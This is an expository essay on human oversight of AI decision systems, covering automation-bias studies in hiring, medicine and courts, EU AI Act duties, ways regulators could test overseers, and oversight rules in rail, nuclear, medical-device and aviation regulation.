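In an American study, people followed biased advice much more closely. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 members of the public to screen résumés for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two of the candidates were white men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with similar qualifications, and the fifth was unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations, which let them control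 the degree and direction of the bias.

Without AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the simulated AI recommended only white candidates for high-status jobs, participants favoured white candidates 90 per cent of the time. When it recommended only non-white candidates, participants favoured them about as strongly. With milder bias, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. For example, when the AI favoured white candidates for high-status jobs about 74 per cent of the time, participants did so 75 per cent of the time. Even participants who called the recommendations poor changed their choices in some conditions.

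Anyone who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other, so "favoured" in the 90 per cent figure means only that a group got two of the three places. The bias would reduce the other group's interviews but not eliminate them.

The candidates were also so alike that participants had little reason to disagree with the AI. The Italian and German professionals, by contrast, chose between people of different ages, incomes and education. This may explain much of the gap between the two studies. If it does, a loan officer would rely on the score most in close cases, where the file leaves her without a strong view.

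The American participants could hardly have known that the AI was biased, because each saw only two sets of biased recommendations. Two white candidates recommended for one job could be a coincidence. The pattern shows only across many decisions, which supports Baum and Laux's suggestion of a second reviewer who looks at the totals. The participants were also not recruiters, and some were probably paying little attention, since they chose the unqualified candidate in 15 per cent of the original trials.

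People did not reliably remove an AI system's bias in either study. In the American study, the AI's advice made people's otherwise fair choices unfair. In the European study, people were already biased, and a fair model improved their treatment of men but not of foreigners. A regulator would therefore learn little by checking only the software or only the overseer, and would need to compare the final decisions for each group.

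### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical studies can check a decision against a known diagnosis, which is harder to do with hiring decisions. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews several medical studies in which the AI was wrong. In one, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among very experienced radiologists, from 82 to 46 per cent.

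An AI system can also mislead people by flagging nothing. Ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without prompts to 39 per cent with them. Skitka found the same kind of omission error in simulated cockpits. The breast-screening study was small, however, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

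Language models can mislead doctors in a similar way. In a randomised trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70 per cent did. For some of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions, in three of the six cases according to Sánchez. Those doctors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but it was not enough to protect them from the errors. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

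People may be no more easily misled by AI systems than by other people. In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it came from an AI system or a human expert. This somewhat weakens the case for treating AI advice as a special legal problem, since hospitals already let doctors consult fallible colleagues. But one AI system can give the same wrong advice in hundreds of hospitals, so its errors can reach far more doctors than a colleague's.

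Planted errors may be more or less convincing than those a system makes itself. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* by using a system's own errors. They built CORA, a language-model system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources and could change their own answer.

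The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. The published counts also show how CORA would have done alone on the same questions:

| Who answered | Wrong answers in 736 decisions | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 215 | 29.2% |
| Physicians after seeing CORA's answer | 128 | 17.4% |
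| CORA alone | 92 | 12.5% |

The physicians were more accurate with CORA's advice than without it, but less accurate than CORA alone. They corrected 31 of its 92 errors, or 34 per cent, and gave a wrong final answer in 67 decisions where CORA was right. Only about a third of the overrides that affected accuracy were improvements, so overriding did more harm than good if all errors are equally serious.

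The result shows that measuring only whether doctors improve with AI can hide how much good advice they reject. It does not justify letting CORA treat patients, because a multiple-choice question supplies the relevant facts, while a doctor in a clinic has to examine the patient and work out which facts matter.

CORA's citations seem to have affected which advice the physicians accepted. When a physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, the physician switched to a wrong answer in 15 of 23 decisions where at least one source seemed to support CORA's answer, and in 2 of 25 when no source seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random. A physician who already found the answer convincing may also have been more likely to think a source supported it. Still, the result is a warning to a bank that hopes to help its officers by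 attaching written reasons to every score.

### When the system is better than the person using it

In one trial, 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases with their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. According to Sánchez, the doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and the others 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The researchers suggested that the doctors had written poor prompts or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impressions, but did not test these explanations.

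Later trials of doctors using AI were more encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one in which doctors made better decisions about patients' care with GPT-4, though they took longer. In another trial, from 2026, doctors diagnosed better with AI, whether they saw its opinion before or after giving their own. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial. *AI Consilium* also cites a synthesis of such studies, which finds that language models help clinicians on average, but that the benefit varies widely and that many of the studies have a substantial risk of bias.

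These results match the prediction from Vaccaro and colleagues' older experiments, since the AI did better than the doctors, and doctors using the AI did no better than the AI alone. They also fit Green's complaint about asking staff to correct an algorithm that predicts better than they do.

Less experienced people seem to gain more from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the gains. A bank might see the largest improvement among its newest officers, who would probably also be the least able to recognise a bad score.

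### Breast screening with fewer readings

MASAI, a large Swedish trial, shows people and AI working well together. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI arm, according to Lund University, a risk score determined whether each mammogram got one reading or two, and the system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

Sánchez reports results for 105,934 women. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and the reading workload fell by 44 per cent. The additional cancers could have been harmless, or readers could still have been missing dangerous ones. The researchers therefore waited to see how many women developed symptoms or received a diagnosis between screening rounds. These "interval cancers" include tumours that the screening missed.

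*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to Sánchez. This difference could be due to chance, so the trial showed that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse, but not that it was better. Screening with AI caught a larger share of all cancers, 80.5 per cent compared with 73.8 per cent, and was equally good at clearing healthy women, but nobody yet knows whether using AI saves lives.

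This is consistent with the British study in which readers overlooked cancers that the AI had missed. Radiologists in Sweden may have done the same, but the system would still help if it drew their attention to more cancers than it led them to overlook. The trial shows that AI with one or two radiologists can match or beat two radiologists without AI, but it can't show how much the radiologists add to the AI because it had no group in which the AI read the mammograms alone.

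MASAI used the system to decide where human attention should go. The bank could similarly give straightforward applications a short review and assign a second officer to difficult ones. This would work only if the score distinguished difficult applications from straightforward ones. If the system gave parents returning from leave low scores with high confidence, their applications would get the short review.

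### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

During a colonoscopy, an AI system can mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. Doctors look especially for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reports that in a trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 per cent of patients when they used AI and in 40.4 per cent when they did not.

Other studies have found a smaller benefit. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* compared about 17,600 colonoscopies in routine practice and found adenomas in 29.5 per cent of those with AI and 27.3 per cent of those without. In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a randomised trial with highly experienced doctors, AI made no significant difference. Results from a controlled trial may therefore overstate what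 a hospital will gain from the same kind of system.

A Polish study raised the further possibility that doctors who use AI get worse at working without it. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 doctors at four centres performed without AI, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced it into routine practice and 648 in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The researchers told The Hospitalist that every participant had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. According to Scientific American, they think that constant exposure to AI can make clinicians less motivated and focused.

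If they are right, the bank's officers could also become worse at judging applicants without the score. Bainbridge expected this decline over years of monitoring, but the Polish doctors' results fell within months. That speed suggests a change in attention more than a loss of knowledge.

The study compared two periods without a control group, so other changes could explain the fall. For instance, once the centres had AI, doctors may have used it for the patients most likely to have adenomas, leaving fewer to find in the unaided procedures. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but could not rule this out. The decline was also greater in centres that started with higher detection rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall anyway.

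A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted procedures in which a doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres:

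| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between patients, their results without AI were about the same at the end as at the beginning, so they had neither lost skill nor learned from the system.

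The Norwegian trial was planned in advance and followed the same doctors for longer, so it is better evidence on whether skill lasts after AI is gone. But it does not refute the Polish study. The Norwegian trial's margin of error includes a fall among experienced doctors from 28 to about 23 per cent, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The Polish doctors also worked in centres that still used AI, so they may have got used to its help and relaxed when it was off, whereas the Norwegian doctors knew that it had gone. Together, the studies do not establish either that AI destroys professional skill or that it is harmless.

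### Officials who override scores

Courts and child welfare agencies offer evidence from real decisions, some of it older than the medical trials. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release defendants before trial. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it from differences between judges who handled similar cases. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent improved on the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

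The good judges seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm did not have, and to have reacted less to striking recent events. This supports Green's presumption against relying on overseers, but it also shows that some people can be good at the job even when average performance is poor. An organisation that recorded how each person's overrides turned out could in principle give discretion to those who use it well. Judges would probably resist being ranked this way, with some reason, since a court that removed discretion from its less accurate judges would be interfering with their independence.

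Human judges sometimes make better decisions than the algorithm advising them. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed an experiment in Wisconsin that randomly determined whether a judge saw a defendant's risk assessment. Seeing it did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, but following the assessment automatically, without a judge, would have made the decisions worse.

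The best evidence for human oversight comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff take calls about possible abuse or neglect and use a risk score to help decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

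The staff also narrowed the racial gap in investigations. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, calculated that the algorithm alone would have led to a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. This is the opposite of what happened with the American résumés, though a smaller gap does not prove that the county investigated the right families.

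The call screeners had an advantage over the résumé screeners. The score relied on administrative data, while the call screeners heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit what they had heard. A loan officer who talks to applicants might have a similar advantage, but one who sees only the data that produced the score would not.

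### Why some combinations do better

The studies suggest that people are most useful when they know something the system does not. It also helps if they can check its advice without redoing the whole task. Sánchez suggests that easier checking is one reason AI has helped more in mammography and colonoscopy than in open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can look at a marked spot and decide whether it is a growth, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is a hypothesis, since no trial has varied the effort of checking while holding everything else constant. It also applies only to what the system marks, because checking for a cancer it has missed still means reading the whole image.

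By this standard, the bank's set-up is poor. The score of 41 is a conclusion that doesn't point to anything in the file, so the officer has to assess the applicant herself to check it. If the system flagged that the income on the form did not match the payslip, she could check that in seconds.

The hypothesis cannot explain everything. People may also quickly misread something that is quick to check. Physicians could check CORA's citations but still accepted wrong answers that the sources seemed to support. *AI Consilium* also mentions an experiment in which biased advice made clinicians less accurate even when it came with a visual explanation.

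Stylised experiments are better at showing that a problem exists than at measuring its size. In the mammogram experiment with planted errors, 30 per cent of the test suggestions were wrong, and in the ChatGPT trial half of the cases contained errors. The bank's system is wrong 2 per cent of the time. With errors that rare, the bank's officer would probably catch a smaller share of them than people do in experiments. But she may catch more because she has months to learn how the system behaves, and because a mistake has real consequences for her and the applicant. A session of six or sixteen cases cannot show which of these effects is stronger.

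The evidence may also make AI look safer than it is. Sánchez points out that researchers usually design trials large enough to detect a benefit but seldom large enough to detect harm. The best evidence of benefit therefore comes from trials with thousands of patients, while the evidence of harm comes from studies of a few dozen doctors reading test cases. The MASAI researchers could check for one kind of harm, missed cancers, because these often show up later. A bank can't check in the same way whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid their loans.

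## Whether oversight can be made to work, and tested

Researchers explain these poor results in two ways. Green thinks most people cannot reliably check an algorithm's output, so lawmakers should not depend on human checks. A group of psychologists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists, many at German universities, thinks overseers often lack what they need to do the job. If they are right, regulators could require better arrangements and test whether these work.

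### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power.** She can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, but with a tool that assesses university applicants, it may be enough that she can disregard its advice. A broken stop button gives her no causal power, and neither does an employer who ignores her objections.
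- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough to recognise a risk and what would avert it. She does not have to know everything about the system.
- **Self-control.** She can choose what to do and then do it. She lacks self-control if the work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk.

In their view, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens. So if an overseer had the right intentions but was still ineffective, she lacked at least one of the first three, and her employer cannot fairly treat her as fully responsible. A bank that accepted this could not call its loan officer a safeguard, deny her what she needed to be one, and then blame her for an error.

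The loan officer has causal power, because no decision takes effect without her signature and she may disagree with the score. Nothing suggests that she has bad intentions. But she clearly lacks epistemic access, because she does not know why an applicant scored 41, or that the score ignores parental leave. If she sees in the file that the applicant has been on leave, she may assume that the score already accounts for it. Her self-control is also doubtful, since her attention may drift when 49 recommendations in 50 are right. A one-page note on what the score leaves out would improve her epistemic access and cost the bank almost nothing, whereas a stop button would not solve either problem.

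The conditions are more useful for diagnosing failures than for predicting them. An overseer's knowledge counts as sufficient if it lets her do the job, so the bank still has to test whether she knows enough.

One condition may also affect another. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those with one. These findings concern feelings, not performance, but an officer whose overrides never count might also stop trying to understand the decisions.

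### Several layers of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) develops these conditions into a framework for organisations. It divides oversight into at least three layers. Real-time overseers correct individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic overseers look for patterns across many cases and can have the system retrained or redesigned. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. The loan officer is a real-time overseer, while an analyst who compared refusal rates for parents returning from leave with those for other applicants would be a systemic overseer.

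The framework also breaks epistemic access into three questions: whether the information is available, whether the overseer notices it, and whether she interprets it correctly. If the parental leave appears only on page nine of the file, the information is available, but the officer may not read that far. If she does, she may not realise that the leave matters. A clearer screen would help her notice the leave, and training would help her understand its significance.

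She must also have the authority to intervene and be able to use it in practice. An officer who had to write a two-page memo for each override would not have time to do so.

Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who did what showed that each of two overseers might leave a problem to the other. The researchers did not test whether using the template reduces errors.

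In their framework, Gaube and colleagues accept part of the critics' case, saying that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring and that some oversight may not be humanly possible. This suggests that both explanations are partly right. People are naturally bad at watching for one wrong score among sixty files. Comparing refusal rates each month does not need the same constant attention, but it comes too late to prevent that month's wrong refusals.

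### Remedies for missing knowledge

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, surveys many remedies in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). One of the most popular is to explain the system's output, but this can backfire. In an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations significantly reduced accuracy when they came with limited but easily understood explanations. Other research cited by the EDPS suggests that well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias, and that people value them most when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and something is at stake.

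Simple explanations therefore seem able to help or to mislead, which may depend on whether they give the overseer something to check. If the loan officer read "Income fell by half in March", she would check the payslips and might discover the parental leave. "Weak overall financial profile" sounds like a reason but gives her nothing specific to check.

Training helps to a limited extent. In Skitka's study, it reduced by about a third the number of wrong directives that students obeyed, but did not help them notice what the computer had missed. The EDPS recommends showing overseers examples of the system's failures, because research has found that encountering failures during training can reduce automation bias.

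Another remedy is to have the officer record her own decision before she sees the score. The EDPS suggests this for work that is not urgent, partly because it helps to reveal automation bias. The bank could see how often she changed her decision after seeing the score, and later check some of those changes.

People who record a decision first can still be swayed by bad advice. The physicians who used CORA had all answered alone first, and still abandoned some right answers. No comparison group saw CORA's answer at the start, so the experiment cannot show how much answering first helped. In the diagnosis trial that varied the order, AI helped doctors either way. For the bank, recording a decision first would also take up much of the time that the score was supposed to save.

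### Remedies for lapses of attention

Airport X-ray systems sometimes show screeners fictitious threats at unpredictable moments and immediately tell them whether they spotted the threat. The EDPS recommends similar methods to keep overseers alert, but gives no figure for how much they help. Laboratory research on rare targets supports the idea, although a similar method also increased false alarms. If a bank planted errors in its officers' files, the officers might therefore catch more wrong scores but also overturn more correct ones.

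Lighter workloads should help too, although nobody has established a safe number of files. Having fewer tasks helped people in the gauge experiment, but the experiment did not test giving them more time for each task. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran small workshops where people had twenty minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, less than fifteen seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. The researchers were studying how to design better screens and did not compare the accuracy of these approaches.

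Suppose the bank's officer reviewed only twenty files a day, for 21 minutes each, and the other forty decisions went out unread. If the bank chose the twenty at random, she would see only a third of the wrong recommendations. She would have to catch 90 per cent of those, rather than 30 per cent, to correct as many as before. But she would also have fewer chances to overturn correct recommendations.

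The bank could do better by sending her the most doubtful files. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which a system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen minimum probability, such as 98 per cent. If the set contained only "lend" or only "refuse", the decision would go out automatically. If it contained both, the officer would decide. The guarantee is an average across applicants, so the system could still give a single, wrong answer for parents returning from leave, and the officer would never see those files.

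A second reviewer can also help or harm, depending on who can overturn a recommendation. The table uses the same officer as before, who catches 30 per cent of the system's errors and wrongly overturns 3 per cent of its correct recommendations. It assumes the second officer performs equally well and the two officers' mistakes are independent.

| Arrangement for 10,000 recommendations, 200 of them wrong | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors remaining |
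|---|---|---|---|
| No officer | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| One officer | 60 | 294 | 434 |
| Two officers, either of whom can override | 102 | 579 | 677 |
| Two officers, who must agree to override | 18 | 9 | 191 |

The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification works like the third arrangement, because either person can block a match. This makes sense if acting on a wrong match is much worse than missing a right one. Requiring both officers to agree to an override suits a bank that counts all errors equally, though it barely improves on having no officer. It also adds less work than it seems to, because the second officer needs to see only the 354 files that the first wants to override. In practice, two officers with the same training who see the same score would often make the same mistakes, so both arrangements would perform more like a single officer.

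The EDPS distinguishes between reviewers who work in sequence and those who decide separately without knowing each other's views. Separate decisions are less likely to repeat one person's bias.

Requiring approval for overrides also gives managers a way to suppress them. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. The second reviewer should therefore be someone who does not benefit from keeping overrides rare.

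### Why awareness of bias is a weak legal duty

The AI Act names only one of these problems, automation bias, and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias, and found little in the legislative history to explain why lawmakers chose this one.

A vendor could claim to comply by putting a paragraph about automation bias in its manual. The duty is also narrow because it covers only awareness of the bias, and halving the officer's workload might reduce her bias without making her more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, regulators should ask whether the vendor's measures reduce bias. Their reading is sensible, but a vendor could reply that lawmakers could have required a reduction in bias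 and chose to require awareness instead.

The clause also does not address algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice because it comes from a machine. A cautious vendor might design its screen to make officers doubt the score, and the resulting wrong overrides would harm the bank and its applicants rather than the vendor. In the table, a single officer already adds almost five errors for each one she corrects.

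Automation bias is hard to prove in a single case. If the loan officer signs a wrong refusal, she may have trusted the score too much, or read the file and made an ordinary mistake. Psychologists usually need many decisions to identify a bias, and restaging the officer's work for a court would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the time stamps on her decisions and what she had been told about automation bias. A signature after twenty seconds would suggest that she had not read the file, but one after seven minutes would not settle whether she had trusted the score too much.

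A high rate of agreement with the system also proves little. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The loan officer, an imperfect overseer, would agree with the bank's system about 96 per cent of the time, while a perfect overseer would agree 98 per cent of the time, because the system is right that often.

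People also sometimes disagree about the right outcome. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from earlier research, the provider of a hiring system considers its results fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so it fails because the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. Selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An employer might reasonably see no unfairness, and a court would apply non-discrimination law rather than the provider's threshold. Without agreement on the right outcome, it is hard to show that bias led the overseer to a wrong decision.

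A further problem is that the clause applies to the provider, but the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace. The vendor controls the screen and the instructions, while the bank controls the officer's workload and most of her training. Laux and Ruschemeier think the deployer's duty to provide competent, trained and supported overseers should include addressing the causes of bias it controls. Even then, if a tired officer missed a badly placed warning, it would be hard to decide which company had broken the law.

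### Official guidance and the missing standard

The EDPS paper, which does not offer a legal interpretation of the AI Act, recommends much more than awareness. It advises organisations to give overseers enough time and decent working conditions, and to make sure they do not fear punishment for overriding the system. Where overseers rely heavily on the system's recommendations, it advises the organisation to treat the system as if it were deciding alone.

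Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, gives more specific advice on the automation bias clause. Its non-binding guide (AESIA, 2025) suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to see whether overseers notice. The provider would build this mode, and the deployer would use it before launch and in training. This gives each company a clear task and replaces a vague duty of awareness with something an inspector can check, although the guide sets no pass mark.

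AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because in live use they could cause real mistakes. This is a good reason not to alter a real applicant's score, but the bank could add fictitious applications to the officer's daily queue and remove them before any letter went out. Testing during ordinary work is valuable because people behave differently when they expect to find something, as the breast cancer specialists did.

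The two bodies also differ on responsibility. AESIA wants overseers to understand that final responsibility lies with the people who interact with the system. The EDPS warns against making overseers scapegoats, and wants investigators to ask why the system and its procedures let an error through. AESIA's wording may make officers more careful, but a bank could also use it to blame an officer for an error she had little chance of catching.

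A European technical standard could settle some of these questions. Once the EU has formally recognised a harmonised standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act it covers. The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. It was still in development in December 2025, according to AESIA. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. They consider testing each oversight arrangement possibly the "gold standard", but because of the cost, they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will require it.

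### What a regulator could measure

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to inspect human oversight. An auditor using a checklist would confirm that the overseer had received training and that the system had a stop button. This is cheap, but a company could pass even if its overseers never caught an error. An auditor using an empirical test would observe whether overseers detected wrong outputs and overrode them correctly. This requires expertise in studying people, and a company might have to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by testing only when a checklist leaves doubt.

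That combination risks missing the companies with the best paperwork. A regulator could instead test a random sample of companies, using four measures:

| Measure | What it would show | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors caught | Whether the officer notices wrong scores | The bank plants obvious errors or warns her in advance |
| Share of overrides that are right | Whether her interventions improve decisions | She overrides only when she is certain |
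| Time spent on each file | Whether she could have read it | She leaves files open while doing something else |
| What an override costs her | Whether she is free to disagree | Managers discourage overrides without writing anything down |

Critics could object that a bank would learn to pass such tests without improving its oversight. Langer and colleagues are concerned that, without concrete standards, a company can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best available. Concrete measures reduce that problem, but people can manipulate them.

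Combining measures would make the test harder to game. An officer could catch every planted error by overturning every recommendation, so the test should also include fictitious files with correct scores. If she overturned 30 per cent of the wrong scores and 30 per cent of the correct ones, she would show no ability to tell them apart. The regulator could also choose the planted errors itself, base them on the system's past mistakes, and keep their timing secret from the bank.

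The regulator would need enough test files for a reliable result. If an officer received one planted error a week for a year and caught 30 per cent of them, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 43 per cent. With one a day, the range would narrow to about 24 to 36 per cent. But one a day would nearly double the number of errors she saw, which might make her more alert than an officer who was not being tested.

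The consequences for an officer of overriding the system are the hardest of the four to measure. A regulator could compare the pay, discipline and promotion of officers who often override with those of officers who seldom do, and interview them without their managers present. It should also look at performance targets. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically issued welfare debt notices, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but the EDPS says many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

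Small companies would struggle to pay for all this. Langer and colleagues worry that such companies already lack the resources to work out what the law requires, and a lender with two officers could hardly afford a psychologist to test them. The regulator could write one set of test files for all small lenders, but it would have to keep replacing the files as officers learned to recognise the fictitious applicants.

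## Whether one set of rules can fit every setting

Test files written for small lenders would be no use to an airline or a hospital. Anyone who wants to regulate the handover as a single subject must assume it is similar enough across settings for the same rules, or at least the same kind of test, to work. Several industries have for decades regulated how people supervise machines, so their rules are a good place to check that assumption.

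### Trains, reactors and medical devices

Crootof and colleagues take their models from three American industries, whose regulators differ mainly in how much detail they write down.

Railways have the most detailed rules, which cover systems that stop a train automatically to prevent an accident. Designers have to allow for a driver's imperfect memory and limited ability to process information. The screen may use no more than seven colours and must put urgent information in the centre of the driver's view. The driver must get enough warning before having to act, and the system must report what it did and why. To limit overreliance, designers must keep the driver "in the loop" for at least thirty minutes at a time. To help show that it complies, a company submits a safety plan with a human factors analysis. It also keeps a log of hazards and records its assumptions about how people will perform,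 so that it can later compare them with actual performance.

Nuclear regulations are shorter and leave the detail to guidance. At Three Mile Island in 1979, an instrument wrongly showed an open valve as closed. Since then, certain applicants for permission to build a reactor have had to submit a control room design that reflects "state-of-the-art human factor principles". One guide covers displays, alarms, workstations and automation in 563 pages.

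Another guide, NUREG-0711, sets out how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff should review an applicant's whole human factors programme. Its twelve elements include studying problems at earlier plants, dividing tasks between people and machines, and monitoring operators' performance once the plant is running. The applicant also has to test the complete control room on a realistic simulator. Crews work through normal operations and emergencies while assessors check whether the crew and the equipment together keep the plant safe. The applicant records the problems this reveals and has to fix the important ones.

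Medical device rules are the least specific, presumably because the users and their surroundings vary more. For certain devices, such as machines that compress the chest during a cardiac arrest, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires tests showing that the design and labelling allow the intended users to use the device effectively. In its guidance, the FDA asks companies to consider whether the room might be dark or noisy, but lets them choose the colours. In the main test, representative users carry out the important tasks in realistic conditions, and the company investigates their errors. The FDA recommends testing at least fifteen people from each distinct group of users, so nurses and patients would count separately.

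Fifteen people are usually enough to reveal a common problem. If a confusing screen misleads one user in ten, the chance that it misleads at least one of the fifteen is 1 − 0.9<sup>15</sup>, or 79 per cent. If it misleads one in fifty, the chance is 26 per cent. A bank that copied this test would probably find out whether its officers misunderstood the score, but it would need many more files to learn how often they missed a wrong score.

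All three regulators require companies to take into account the people who will use their equipment. But Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that some of these rules do not concern automated systems.

### Cockpits, and a wrong assumption about pilots

Since 2013, section 25.1302 of the American rules for large aircraft has required makers to show that trained pilots can safely perform all the tasks the flight deck equipment is intended for. The equipment must behave predictably and let pilots intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make. European regulators have an equivalent rule. Makers can show compliance through design descriptions, analysis, simulator sessions and flight tests. The rule covers equipment in combination as well as separately, which partly fills the gap that Elish found in the certification of autopilots.

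Aviation had long experience of such work when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had applied to certify the MAX before section 25.1302 took effect, so the crashes were a failure of the wider certification system rather than of that rule.

The MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It assumed that if the software activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the movement as a familiar type of fault and respond within about four seconds.

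Indonesian investigators found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines but were wrong, and had helped to make relying on a single sensor seem acceptable. America's National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to the unwanted movement, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause it. That failure would also set off a stall warning and other alerts, competing for the pilots' attention. In 2020 a House of Representatives committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic.

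The assumption was one of several causes. The Indonesian investigators also listed maintenance failures and the crew's handling of the emergency. American and French investigators thought the Ethiopian report should have covered the actions of that flight's crew more fully.

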